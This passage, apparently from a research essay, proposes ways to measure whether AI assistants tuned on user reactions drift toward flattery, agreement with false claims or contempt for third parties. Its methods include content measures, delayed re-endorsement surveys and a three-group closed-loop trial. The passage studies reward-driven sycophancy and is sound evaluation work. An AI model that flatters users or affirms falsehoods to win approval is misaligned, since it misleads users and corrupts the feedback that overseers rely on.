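In Meta's results, hearts rose 9.7% for the moderate model, with an interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. With 20 prompts per user, a within-user correlation (ρ) of just 0.01 would widen that interval enough to include zero. The interval for the aggressive model's 28% rise would still exclude zero even if ρ were 0.05. Meta could settle this by calculating the interval from differences between users.

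Measuring content gives far more statistical power than measuring reactions, because every reply has content but few get a heart. At the rates in Meta's trial, the 2% subgroup would have about 144 replies containing "bye" with the baseline model and 400 with the moderate one. That difference would be unmistakable. A test for a change in hearts would have about 20 hearts to analyze. Any company worried about a small group of users should therefore examine what its assistant writes to them, as well as how they rate it.

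### Chronological feeds and second thoughts

Feed audits that compare a ranked feed with a chronological one isolate the ranking's effect at one moment, but miss its earlier effects on what people post and whom they follow. An assistant has no chronological version, but a company can ask users later whether they still endorse a reply they rated. This might catch advice that felt good at first but turned out badly. Suppose that for every million prompts, the old version gets 1,000 thumbs up, of which users would later withdraw 100, and the new version gets 1,200, of which they would withdraw 220. The number of thumbs up rises by 20%, but the number of replies users still endorse rises by only 9%, from 900 to 980.

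Asking users later can also miss problems. Someone who still believes a flattering falsehood will endorse it again, and someone who has come to prefer flattery will sincerely endorse a flattering reply. People who had a bad experience may have stopped using the product and never see the question. The company should therefore survey a random sample of users, including those who gave no rating and those who left, and ask what happened as well as how they feel about the reply.

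### Measuring a closed loop

None of these methods shows by itself whether drift reinforces itself. To test this, a company would have to tune an assistant several times on real users' reactions and compare it with one tuned equally often without those reactions. Comparing it only with the original model would not be enough, because further training can change a model regardless of the data used.

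A third group would help separate the effect of the feedback loop from the effect of repeated tuning. All three groups would start from the same model and have the same other rewards, amount of training and reference policy.

| Group | User signals in each round of training |
|---|---|
| Control | None |
| Fixed data | Reactions to the first version, used again in every round |
| Closed loop | New reactions from the group's own users to its latest version |

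The difference between the first two groups is the effect of tuning on user signals, and the difference between the last two is mostly the effect of feedback, although new data also keep the reward model accurate as the assistant changes. Each user would have to stay in one group throughout, and their reactions could train only that group's model.

The company would then track outcomes it had never used as rewards, such as contempt for third parties, agreement with false claims, and whether users later stood by their ratings. It would score every saved version of the assistant on the same private prompts. It should also give each version to some new users in every round. If long-standing users rate the same version differently than new users do, the assistant may have changed its users, though some of the gap could come from dissatisfied people leaving.

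If users' tastes stay fixed and each round measures distance from the latest model, the odds of a trait should grow by the same factor every round, as in the earlier worked example. Faster growth would suggest that the loop strengthens itself. Slower growth could mean that users are tiring of the trait or that another reward is counteracting it. Two rounds aren't enough to distinguish these patterns, so the trial needs at least three and preferably more.

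Four existing projects each have some of the necessary parts.

| | Several rounds | Real users | Control without user signals | Outcomes outside the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Farewells, questions, tone |
| Nie and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Tone, emojis |
| Jackson and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Frequency of edits |
| Williams and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks |

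Meta's heart trial comes closest to showing what causes drift, and its work on chat characters comes closest to tracking drift over many rounds with real users. A feedback loop may also run outside the main model. OpenAI said in 2025 that it continuously trains GPT-5's router, which selects the model that answers a message, on signals including users' preferences and when they switch models. Tests of any single model would not detect drift in the router.

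Repeating the heart trial over several rounds would require many users, because the closed-loop group would need about a hundred million new prompts each round to collect as many hearts as Meta used. That scale would at least solve the problem of small subgroups. With a hundred million prompts in each group, a subgroup with 2% of them would yield about 2,000 hearts, enough to detect an increase of roughly 6% if prompts were independent. Since running the trial might mean deliberately making an assistant worse, the company should decide beforehand how much harm would be enough to stop it, and let people outside the product team make that decision.
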